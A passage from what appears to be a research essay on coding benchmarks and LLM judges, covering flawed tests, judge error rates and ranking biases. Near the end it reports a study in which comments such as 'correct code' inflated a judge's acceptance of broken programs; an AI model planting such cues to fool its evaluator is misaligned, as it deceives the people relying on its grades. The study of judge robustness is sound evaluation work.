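Most of DevBench's intervals are only a few tenths of a point wide, which might seem like evidence against errors of this kind. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew scores at random from the ones they had, with repeats allowed, until they had a new set of the same size, and then took its average. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

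The method estimates how much an average would change with a different sample of similar tasks. It can't detect a fault that affects the whole sample, because every resample contains the same fault. In the extreme case of Mistral's C# result, all 1,500 answers failed, so every resample has a pass rate of 0% and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The result most likely to be wrong is therefore the most precise in the benchmark by this measure.

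The same applies to a judge that used a different prompt for some files, or to a limit that cut off a model's answers. More completions would narrow the intervals but not make the averages more accurate.

### How to test the effect of thinking

A better experiment would run one model on the same tasks with thinking on and off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would suit this because it still accepts a fixed thinking budget, and Anthropic notes that Claude then thinks on every request. With adaptive thinking, the "on" condition would include an unknown number of answers produced without thinking.

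Both conditions should use the default temperature. If the direct answers came from a temperature of 0.2 and the answers with thinking from the default, any difference could be due to the temperature. The output limit should be far higher than 800 tokens. Anthropic suggests starting with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens for complex tasks, and a limit of 20,000 would then leave ample room for the code. The response also includes the number of thinking tokens, so the researchers could confirm that thinking was on or off as intended and count any answers that still hit the limit.

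The judge should see only the final code, not the thinking or which condition produced it. It should score both sets in one run, in random order, with the same prompt and the same settings, including those for its own thinking, since both of DevBench's judges are capable of it. Mixing in some blank answers and golden completions would provide a basic check. If the blanks do not score near the bottom and the golden completions near the top, the judge's other scores mean little.

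The researchers should then compare the two conditions task by task, which removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. Even if the difference in judge score had a standard deviation of 3 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the average difference over DevBench's 1,800 tasks would be about ±0.14. That is narrow enough to detect an effect much smaller than the 0.93-point gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

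If the January suggestion is right about thinking, the pass rate should rise when thinking is on, and the judge score should stay the same or fall. It would also help to compare judge scores on only the tasks where both answers pass. A lower score for the thinking answers there would point to style or length. A general claim would require repeating the experiment with models from several companies. Testing the effect of reasoning training would require a separate experiment in which every model answers with thinking off.

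## How often do tests misjudge code?

Tests can pass poor code, and they can also fail sound code by requiring something the task description doesn't include. Either error can make an LLM judge's correct verdict look wrong.

Adding assertions helps tests catch more bugs, but it can also make them wrongly reject more code, because each new assertion might rule out a reasonable answer that the test's author didn't think of.

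### Tests that pass poor code

In the January DevBench task where Claude 3.7 Sonnet duplicated `main()` and still passed, the golden completion was only a comment, so a blank answer would almost certainly have passed too. Passing this task is no evidence that a model can write good code. Golnari and colleagues could find similar tasks by checking which tests pass on a blank completion.

The revision hid the Java, C# and C++ assertions that January's models could read, which makes a pass more convincing. It can also make a failure less fair, because a requirement sometimes appears only in an assertion.

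Hidden assertions can still be shallow. One Java task in the revision asks for a method that creates a single shared object the first time the program needs it. If two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) call the method together, each might find the object missing and create its own. The instructions therefore require the method to check for an existing object, take a lock, and check again before creating one. They also require the field that holds the object to be marked `volatile`, so that each thread sees the other's changes.

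Golnari and colleagues say the hidden assertions confirm that the program always gets the same object and that the field is volatile. They say a model that leaves out either check or the `volatile` marking will fail. But the prefix already marks the field as volatile, so the model can't leave that out. If only one thread calls the method, even a version with no lock returns the same object every time. Unless the assertions run several threads at once, they would miss the bug that the task is about.

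Shallow tests are an old problem. In 2023, the EvalPlus project added many more tests to an existing benchmark, and models' scores fell.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes?

Tests can miss more in larger pieces of code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on an issue that the project's developers fixed. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, or set of code changes. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests for the developers' fix and does not break features that worked before.

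METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether the people who maintain these projects would accept patches that pass these tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would merge each one. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI.

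Across the five models, 56% of attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21% of all attempts, or about 37% of those that passed. They accepted 68% of the human patches, which their own projects had once merged. METR treats the rejections of human patches as noise in the reviews and corrects for it by dividing the AI acceptance rate by 68%. After this correction, about 55% of the passing AI patches met the human standard and 45% did not.

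The correction is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly range from 55% to 81%. At 55%, the corrected figure for AI patches would be about 68%, and at 81% it would be about 46%. Even at 68%, maintainers would turn down a substantial share of passing patches.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not work properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons point to bugs that the tests missed, but a rejection for poor quality does not mean the tests were wrong, because they were not designed to measure quality.

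Models with similar test results can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, about the same as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'. A judge that gave GPT-5's patches lower marks for quality would match the maintainers' assessments but not the test results.

The study probably understates what the models could do with help. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also several generations old.

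### Tests that reject sound code

In one TypeScript task from the revised DevBench, the model has to write `pipeline`, a function that passes a value through a series of steps. The visible code calls it twice, with two steps each time. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate type signatures (overloads) for one, two and three steps, which let the compiler check that each step accepts what the previous one produces. The golden completion takes any number of steps but does not check that they fit together.

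One hidden assertion calls `pipeline(1)` with no steps. None of Claude's signatures allows that, so the compiler reported an error and the answer failed. The body of Claude's function matches the golden completion's line for line and would have handled the call correctly.

Golnari and colleagues say that the overloads restrict the function too much. Their objection is reasonable, because a call with four steps would also fail. But nothing in the visible code suggests that anyone would want a pipeline with no steps, and some developers would prefer the stricter version. DevBench's example prompt for writing tasks calls for unstated edge cases like this, so such disputes are likely.

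Another TypeScript task may have been unfair to eight of the nine models. The models had to write a method for bank transfers that returns a record with a `status` field and an optional `reason` field. The comments list error names, such as `daily_limit_exceeded`, without specifying which field they belong in. The golden completion sets the status to `failed` and gives the error name as the reason. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same, but the other eight put the error name in the status field.

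Golnari and colleagues consider this a misreading of the code, which they say allows only "completed" or "failed" as a status. But in the code they print, the status can be any text, and the only visible check on it is for "success". A developer who saw only that code could easily have made the same choice as the eight models.

Eight models also failed the C++ task described earlier, in which the suffix calls a missing function, `tuple_sig`. In that case, the visible code made the requirement clear, and the models overlooked it. A failure shared by most models is a good reason to inspect the test, but the test may be right.

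SWE-bench Verified has many tests of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for features that the description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

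In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. Another problem comes from a patch that fixed three issues in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

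The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

METR found much less of this. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI also looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked for correct solutions among patches that models had written. METR's count could therefore miss an unfair test if the patches that failed it also had real bugs.

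Unfair tests do not affect every model equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning indicates that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. A model that had not been trained on that release could write an equally good fix and fail the tests. This should be less of a problem in DevBench, whose tasks are newly written.

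### Both errors in one benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark of longer tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task under a researcher's supervision and concluded that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

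This audit also looked for tests that check too little. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. It is apparently hard to agree on whether a test is thorough enough, even with access to the code and the reference solution.

The benchmark's top score is 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tests may have accepted incomplete work. For others, the model may have guessed or remembered the details that the tests required.

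### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to reduce both errors. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create 150 tasks and wrote criteria for what they would merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as a blocker.

Tests check what the code does, and an LLM assesses qualities such as readability. Other checks limit how much of the project a solution may change. If the model writes its own tests, they must fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem. When a solution uses different names from the reference tests, an LLM can adapt the tests.

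Before a task is added to the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grading. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the grading rejects it. Both checks would be just as useful for DevBench's assertions.

One FrontierCode task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that should handle every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line of each warning would go there. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a blocker. An LLM judge would be right to mark the code down, even though the code works today.

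Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode's grading makes 81% fewer errors, but they define the figure inconsistently. In one place it refers to wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another to both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions compared with several benchmarks. An LLM does part of the grading, so FrontierCode isn't a fully independent check on LLM judges.

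Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, sets stricter standards for correctness, design and thoroughness than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%, and SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, dropping from third place to last among the six models Cognition compared on both versions. The new reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code on average, so the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from stricter grading and how much from larger tasks.

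### When a judge and the tests disagree

An LLM judge that disagrees with the tests is sometimes right. If it gives a high score to code that failed, it may have missed a bug, or the test may have required something nobody asked for. If it gives a low score to code that passed, it may be too harsh, or the code may duplicate a function, break a convention or contain a bug that no test covers.

However, unfair tests are unlikely to explain DevBench's largest gaps. Llama 4 Maverick has a judge score of 9.13 out of 10 but failed 64% of the time. Even if 30% of DevBench's tasks had unfair tests, about the same as the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and Llama wrote sound code for all of them, its code would still have been broken about a third of the time. A judge that could recognise broken code would be unlikely to give that work an average above 9.

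GPT-5.5's low judge score is harder to assess. The model had the highest pass rate in the revision, but its passing code could have the kinds of faults that maintainers found in GPT-5's patches. Developers could check for such faults by reading a random sample of its completions that passed the tests but scored poorly with the judge. If they would happily accept most of that code, the judge's low scores would be wrong.

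## How well do LLM judges tell working code from broken code?

Researchers can check an LLM judge by giving it programs they have already run against tests. Rejecting a working program is a false rejection, and accepting a broken one is a false acceptance. DevBench asked its judge how relevant and helpful code is, not whether it works. But broken code rarely helps a developer much, so a judge that can't recognise it will also struggle to score helpfulness.

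### Choosing between a working and a broken answer

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to competition programming problems. There were 2,103 pairs of solutions, 2,409 pairs of repairs to faulty programs, and 840 pairs of test cases, each with an input and its expected output. The models had to pick the one correct answer in each pair without running any code. Guessing would be right half the time.

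Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average across the three tasks, at 82%, and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 80%. The 17 thinking models scored between 63% and 82%, while the other nine scored between 53% and 59%. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, reached 66%. Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times as large that Meta trained specifically for judging, reached only 56%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in the revised DevBench, was one of the 26 and chose the working solution in 77% of the code generation pairs. When it saw only the code, it was right 86% of the time for solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 63% for solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting affects the judges. The problems may also differ in difficulty, because a model could contribute a pair only for a problem it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and stronger models have such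 mixed results on harder problems.

Swapping the order of the two answers also changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour whichever answer came second. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

DevBench avoids this problem because its judge scores one answer at a time, but separate scoring often produces ties. When ten of the judges in *CodeJudgeBench* scored each solution from 1 to 5, they gave both solutions in a pair the same score between 37% and 60% of the time. When Qwen3-32B gave the two solutions different scores, it scored the working one higher in 78% of cases. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the broken solution higher more often than the working one.

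### Older judges barely agreed with the tests

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models whether individual functions were correct, 1,405 in Java and 1,281 in Python. Developers wrote 374 of these functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. The judges saw each function and a description of the task, but no reference answer.

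Crupi and colleagues compared the verdicts with test results using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, reached 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

In Java, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the working functions but also 50% of the broken ones. If half of the functions worked, its verdicts would agree with the tests 61% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa would be (0.61 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.22. In Python, it rejected working functions (54%) more often than it accepted broken ones (35%). The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, barely distinguished working code from broken code in Java, accepting 82% of the working functions and 79% of the broken ones.

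All eight judges predate reasoning models and are now outdated. The judges in *CodeJudgeBench* are also old, but its results still matter here because they cover the judge that DevBench uses.

### Newer judges rarely accept broken code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested judges on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, each with a correct and a buggy version of the same design. In 97 pairs, the bug was a code-writing model's mistake, and in the other 17, engineers inserted it by hand. The judges saw one module at a time, along with its specification.

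The twelve judges, which include Claude Haiku 5.5 both with and without thinking, rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 26% of the buggy modules, and the other eleven judges each accepted at most 3.5%.

A low rate of missed bugs means little on its own, because a judge that rejected every module would miss none. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking was far more useful, since it missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct modules.

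Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of short Python programs. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs from the HumanEval benchmark. It rejected 73% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November with six newer models and added Java. Farrag first checked the programs against stronger tests, which left 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. The new judges falsely rejected 10.6% of programs when asked for a verdict alone and 16.0% when also asked to explain and fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt.

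Some of those rejections turned out to be right. One program was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the initial check. With corrected labels, the false rejection rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected.

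The table compares the error rates. For the last three rows they are averages over all the judges.

| Study | Judges | Code | Working code rejected | Broken code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Java | 28% | 50% |
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Python | 54% | 35% |
| Jin and Chen | Five models, verdict only | Python | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| Farrag | Six models, verdict only | Python and Java | 10.6% | 1.0% |
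| Mahmud | Twelve models | Verilog | 23.8% | 4.3% |

The newer judges look much better, but the studies also used different code. Many of the bugs in Farrag's programs were deliberate changes to a correct solution, which may be easier to find than the bugs models write themselves. Mahmud tested this on 42 circuit designs that had both kinds of bug. Across all twelve judges, the miss rate was 5.6% for models' own bugs and 1.8% for artificial ones. DevBench's completions contain models' own mistakes, so the false acceptance rate for them is probably higher than 1%.

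### Why the same judge can be lenient or severe

With the same prompt, GPT-4-turbo tended to be too lenient on Java code and too harsh on Python code, so a model's leniency as a judge can depend on the programming language.

Some errors occur because the judge lacks information. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of mistaken verdicts from all eight judges. In 32% of the false acceptances they examined, the judge lacked information about other code that the function needed to use. In 27%, the description was ambiguous. False rejections more often involved faults that did not exist, such as an error in a statement that was not in the function. In Jin and Chen's study, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% relied on a made-up requirement.

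The prompt can encourage this kind of fault-finding. Mahmud's judges were warned not to assume that valid syntax means correct behaviour, which may have made them more suspicious. Asking for a fix could have a similar effect because it implies that something is broken. DevBench's questions about relevance and helpfulness give the judge much less reason to look for bugs.

Judges also treat code differently depending on who wrote it. GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all working Java functions, but 47% of those written by developers. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. Task difficulty could also explain part of the difference, because the models' working functions probably came more often from easier tasks. Moon, Hwang and colleagues found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026) that surface features that do not affect correctness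 can also sway judges.

Even with constant error rates, a judge can look lenient on one set of programs and severe on another. Let p be the share of programs that work, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. The share of programs that the judge accepts is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

This acceptance rate is higher than p, the share of programs that work, whenever p is below a / (a + r). For GPT-4-turbo in Java, the threshold is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.28), or 64%. The judge would accept too many programs if fewer than 64% of them worked, and too few if more did. The best model in the revised DevBench had a pass rate of 43.5%, so a judge with these error rates would overestimate the share of working programs for all nine models.

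The formula can be rewritten as a + p(1 − r − a), which rises with p as long as r and a add up to less than 1. So if the judge has the same error rates for every model's code, the model with the higher pass rate will still have more of its code accepted, but by a smaller margin. With GPT-4-turbo's error rates in Java, for example, a 16-point difference in pass rate would become a difference of about 3.5 points in acceptance.

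Errors like these could therefore explain why many of DevBench's judge scores are close together, but not why the judge ranked Mistral Medium 3.5 above GPT-5.5.

### Can a judge notice a small change?

A judge that can tell good solutions from bad ones in general may still miss a single wrong operator. In *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with a method that does not ask for an opinion at all. Log-probability scoring uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token of a program, given the task and the tokens before it. For a task t and a program with tokens c₁ to cₙ, the score is

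log P(c | t) = Σ log P(cᵢ | t, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

A higher score means that the model finds the program more predictable.

On HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, the judges, especially the larger ones, did well on model-generated code. But they failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with a minimal change that made them wrong. Log-probability scoring was weaker on generated code but consistently gave the original solution a higher score than the altered one.

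This is probably because changing `<` to `<=` leaves almost all of a program's tokens the same, so the difference between the two scores comes mainly from the changed token and its effect on the tokens after it. Two independently written programs can differ in length, variable names and method, and these differences may easily affect the scores more than a bug does. The original HumanEval solutions have also been public for years, so a model may assign them high probability partly because they were in its training data.

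Other studies found that judges are good at noticing small changes. Crupi and colleagues inserted a bug into each of 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted. Each judge rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. GPT-4-turbo rejected far fewer functions after a rewrite that did not change what they did, but it still rejected 21% of those in Java and 36% of those in Python, so it may have been reacting partly to unusual-looking code when it rejected the buggy versions.

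The studies may disagree because they asked judges different questions. Crupi and colleagues, like Mahmud, asked for a verdict on correctness, while Fedrushkov and colleagues used judges that give a quality score. A judge may reasonably give two nearly identical programs nearly identical quality scores, even if one has a serious bug. DevBench's judge also gives scores, so it could be worse at noticing small bugs than the studies of verdicts suggest.

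### Do judges that reason do better?

Thinking models did much better in *CodeJudgeBench*, but many of them were also newer. Two 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family allow a closer comparison. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba trained on large amounts of code, averaged 57%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, averaged 68%. Both models were told to write their own solution before choosing, so the advantage probably came from reasoning training or longer thinking.

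Of the twelve judges in Mahmud's results, the seven with the longest outputs rejected the fewest correct modules. These seven typically used more than 380 tokens when they reached a correct verdict, and they rejected between 2% and 16% of the correct modules. The other five typically used fewer than 100 tokens and rejected between 29% and 59%.

Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy was 97.4% both with and without thinking. Its typical correct response was 555 tokens long with thinking on and 477 with it off, so it may have written its reasoning in the visible answer when thinking was off.

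Mahmud also varied when the judge gave its explanation. Under the standard prompt, the verdict came first, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted it. For example, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, accepted a circuit and then wrote that the circuit computed XOR instead of the specified XNOR, the opposite function.

For three of the weaker judges, Mahmud separately tested the effects of the output order and the instruction to reason. Asking for a short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Asking for a step-by-step analysis after the verdict lowered it by 1 point, while asking for that analysis before the verdict raised it by 13 points.

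This may explain why Jin and Chen's longer prompts did not help. The prompts asked for the explanation after the verdict, so it could not improve the decision.

Reasoning first made the judges more accurate overall partly by making them less severe, so they also missed more bugs. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 59% to 19%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of missed bugs rose from 2.6% to 14.0%.

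The evidence supports using judges that reason before they decide, but such judges still differ in quality. Among the seven judges with longer responses, the highest false rejection rate was almost nine times the lowest. When Mahmud ran three judges five times on each module and took the majority verdict, accuracy did not improve, because the judges usually repeated the same mistake.

### What changes when a judge sees tests or their results?

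Tests give an LLM judge more information about what the code should do, even if the judge cannot run them. *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (2025) reports that judges with access to tests assessed patches significantly better than judges without access.

The results of running code can also help, depending on what the judge receives. Farrag gave judges the results of running the code on the examples in each task description. With the prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix, false rejections fell by 1.5 points and false acceptances by 0.5 points. After Farrag corrected the labels, the drop in false rejections was only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Examples in a description usually cover ordinary cases, so they probably reveal few of the remaining bugs.

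Full test results can have a much larger effect. Farrag describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues gave six judges the official test results for a coding agent's patches. Five rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Farrag also describes an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues simply told two judges that all the tests had passed, which had no significant effect on their verdicts.

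A judge that is allowed to run code may not run the program it is reviewing. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run Python while it reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken.

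A judge could also write its own tests, but a mistaken test could lead it to reject correct code. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* reports that both this approach and predicting correctness directly work poorly on harder problems.

If DevBench gave its judge the results of the hidden assertions, the judge score would probably agree more closely with Pass@1, but it would no longer be an independent measure, because the judge could lower the score of any failing completion without identifying the fault. Giving the judge only the results of the visible checks would avoid this problem but could make some of its errors worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro's faulty `deepEqual` function passes all seven visible checks, so those results would be further, misleading evidence that it works.

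## Do a judge's relevance and helpfulness scores match what developers think?

Tests can show when a judge is wrong about whether code works, but relevance and helpfulness are more a matter of opinion, so a judge's scores for them should be checked against what developers think. Golnari and colleagues compared DevBench's judge with what developers did with suggestions in their editors and with the marks that three annotators gave to a sample of completions.

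### What does accepting a suggestion show?

Golnari and colleagues took 10,000 completions that developers had accepted unchanged, accepted and then edited, or rejected. They revised the judge's prompt repeatedly and kept the criteria for relevance and helpfulness that best separated the three groups.

This ties the judge to real decisions, but developers decide whether to accept a suggestion quickly, usually before they run anything. They may accept a suggestion as a rough draft, or reject a good one because they already know what they want to type. Accepting code with a hidden bug also leaves the same record as accepting correct code, unless the developer fixes the bug soon enough for the telemetry to count an edit.

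A prompt tuned on these decisions could therefore favour code that looks right at a glance. The telemetry records how long developers took to decide and how much of the code they changed, which could help separate careful acceptances from hasty ones. But code that a developer left unchanged may still be wrong.

### Agreement on 450 completions

Golnari and colleagues then checked the judge on 450 other completions, 75 in each language, compared with 150 in the January check. Three experienced annotators independently scored each completion from 0 to 10. Agreement among the annotators was 0.76, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the judge's.

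The researchers compared the judge's scores with the average of three people's scores, which smooths out individual quirks, so the 0.81 doesn't mean that the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

The choice of completions also affects the correlation. Golnari and colleagues deliberately sampled from different score ranges, which is a good way to find different kinds of errors. But it is easier to put completions in the right order when some are excellent and others are terrible. Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus a random error. If the human scores have a standard deviation of s and the errors have a standard deviation of e, the correlation between the two scores is

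correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

An error of 1.25 points would put about 11% of the judge's scores more than two points out, which is the share DevBench reports. With that error, the correlation is 0.81 when the spread s is 1.7 but only 0.62 when s is 1. The spread within one model's output can be that narrow. For example, Mistral Medium 3.5's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 for its judge scores.

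### The 50 large disagreements

The judge's and annotators' scores differed by more than two points on 50 completions, which Golnari and colleagues sorted by cause. The judge scored 31 of them too high. Nineteen of those 31 contained a subtle bug, such as a loop that stopped one step early or a reference to the wrong variable. The other 12 included code the task did not need, such as extra helper functions or validation, which the judge rewarded and the annotators penalized.

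The judge scored the other 19 too low. Thirteen were translations between code and natural language, in which the judge penalised short, accurate comments for omitting optional details, such as a tag for each parameter. If the sample covered the six categories evenly, those thirteen are about one in six of the translation completions. The remaining six used unusual but valid idioms, such as a chain of conditional expressions instead of `if` and `else` blocks.

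Nineteen subtle bugs is surprisingly few, given that the nine models failed the hidden assertions about two thirds of the time on average. The sample probably included hundreds of failing completions, and the judge and the annotators must have given similar scores to most of them. They may both have noticed the fault, or both missed it. Annotators who read the code without running it would have much the same weakness as the judge, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge can detect bugs.

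The counts also help explain DevBench's odd ranking. The five models from OpenAI and Anthropic have judge scores of about 6, three points below Mistral's. If the sample covered the nine models evenly, about 250 of the completions came from those five. If the annotators had rated those completions as highly as the judge rated Mistral's, the judge's score would have been more than two points below theirs on perhaps a hundred or more. There were only 19 such cases across all nine models, which suggests that the annotators did not rate the five models that highly.

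The annotators therefore seem to have broadly agreed with the judge's low scores for the GPT and Claude completions. They must also have liked most of Mistral's completions, even though two thirds of these failed the tests. Much of the gap between DevBench's test results and the judge's scores may appear with anyone who rates the code by reading it.

A breakdown by model would show whether this is right. With 50 completions per model and errors of the size estimated above, the average difference between the judge and the annotators would be accurate to about ±0.35 points, which is easily enough to check a three-point gap.

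An even sample would also contain about eight of Mistral's C# completions, all of which failed the tests despite a judge score of 9.26. The annotators should have objected if the judge had scored blank answers that highly, but blank answers are not among the reported causes of disagreement. More likely, the judge scored intact code and something went wrong with the files used for the tests.

### Why can a judge still rank models wrongly?

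A model's judge score averages thousands of individual scores. Each of them can be written as

judge score = human score + b + random error

where b is how much the judge favours or disfavours that model's style. Averaging shrinks the random error. With a standard deviation of 1.25 points, it would shift an average over 1,800 tasks by only about 0.03 points. But b stays the same however many completions the judge scores.

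A check of individual completions can easily miss an error of this kind. If b varied between models with a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation in the example above would fall only from 0.81 to 0.78. But that much variation could completely reorder DevBench's five GPT and Claude models, which are all within 0.14 points of each other. Mistral's lead over them is much less likely to disappear.

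In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five LLM judges compared pairs of chatbot answers in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted for one of the two. The judges' individual verdicts agreed poorly with the votes, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ranking of the nine systems differed from the voters' ranking on the order of only 2 of the 36 possible pairs. Claude Opus 5.5's ranking differed on 6 pairs and GPT-6 Luna's on 15.

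More verdicts did not always help. There were 23 pairs of systems where voters had a fairly clear preference. Flash-Lite reliably matched it with just 25 verdicts on 22 of those pairs. Opus 5.5 failed to do so on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. All five judges also rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. (Each case had only one vote, from a user who might have chosen badly, so a judge that disagreed was not necessarily wrong.)

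The errors can reverse a ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a comparison of search systems in which human judges placed some of the reference systems above every system that used an LLM to rank results, while LLM judges placed all the LLM-based systems above those reference systems.

A judge that is asked again usually repeats its mistakes, as Mahmud found with circuit designs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on general tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DevBench's judge, gave highly repeatable verdicts but had the second-strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Its choices were 12.5 percentage points from an even split between the two positions.

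That bias does not affect DevBench's single scores, but its judge runs at a temperature of 1. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% of the time at 1. This inconsistency matters much less for an average over 1,800 tasks than for a single score.

### How superficial changes to code affect a judge

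A judge could prefer a model's code because of features unrelated to how well the code works. Moon and colleagues tested six such features in programs people had written for beginners' programming contests. For each of five languages, they took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 problems and removed all the comments. They then made changes that did not affect what the programs did and asked six models whether each program was correct.

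The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older relative of DevBench's judge, on Python programs.

| Change to the code | Correct programs accepted | Broken programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment that says "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment that claims an expert author | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment that admits inexperience | 76.0% | 32.2% |
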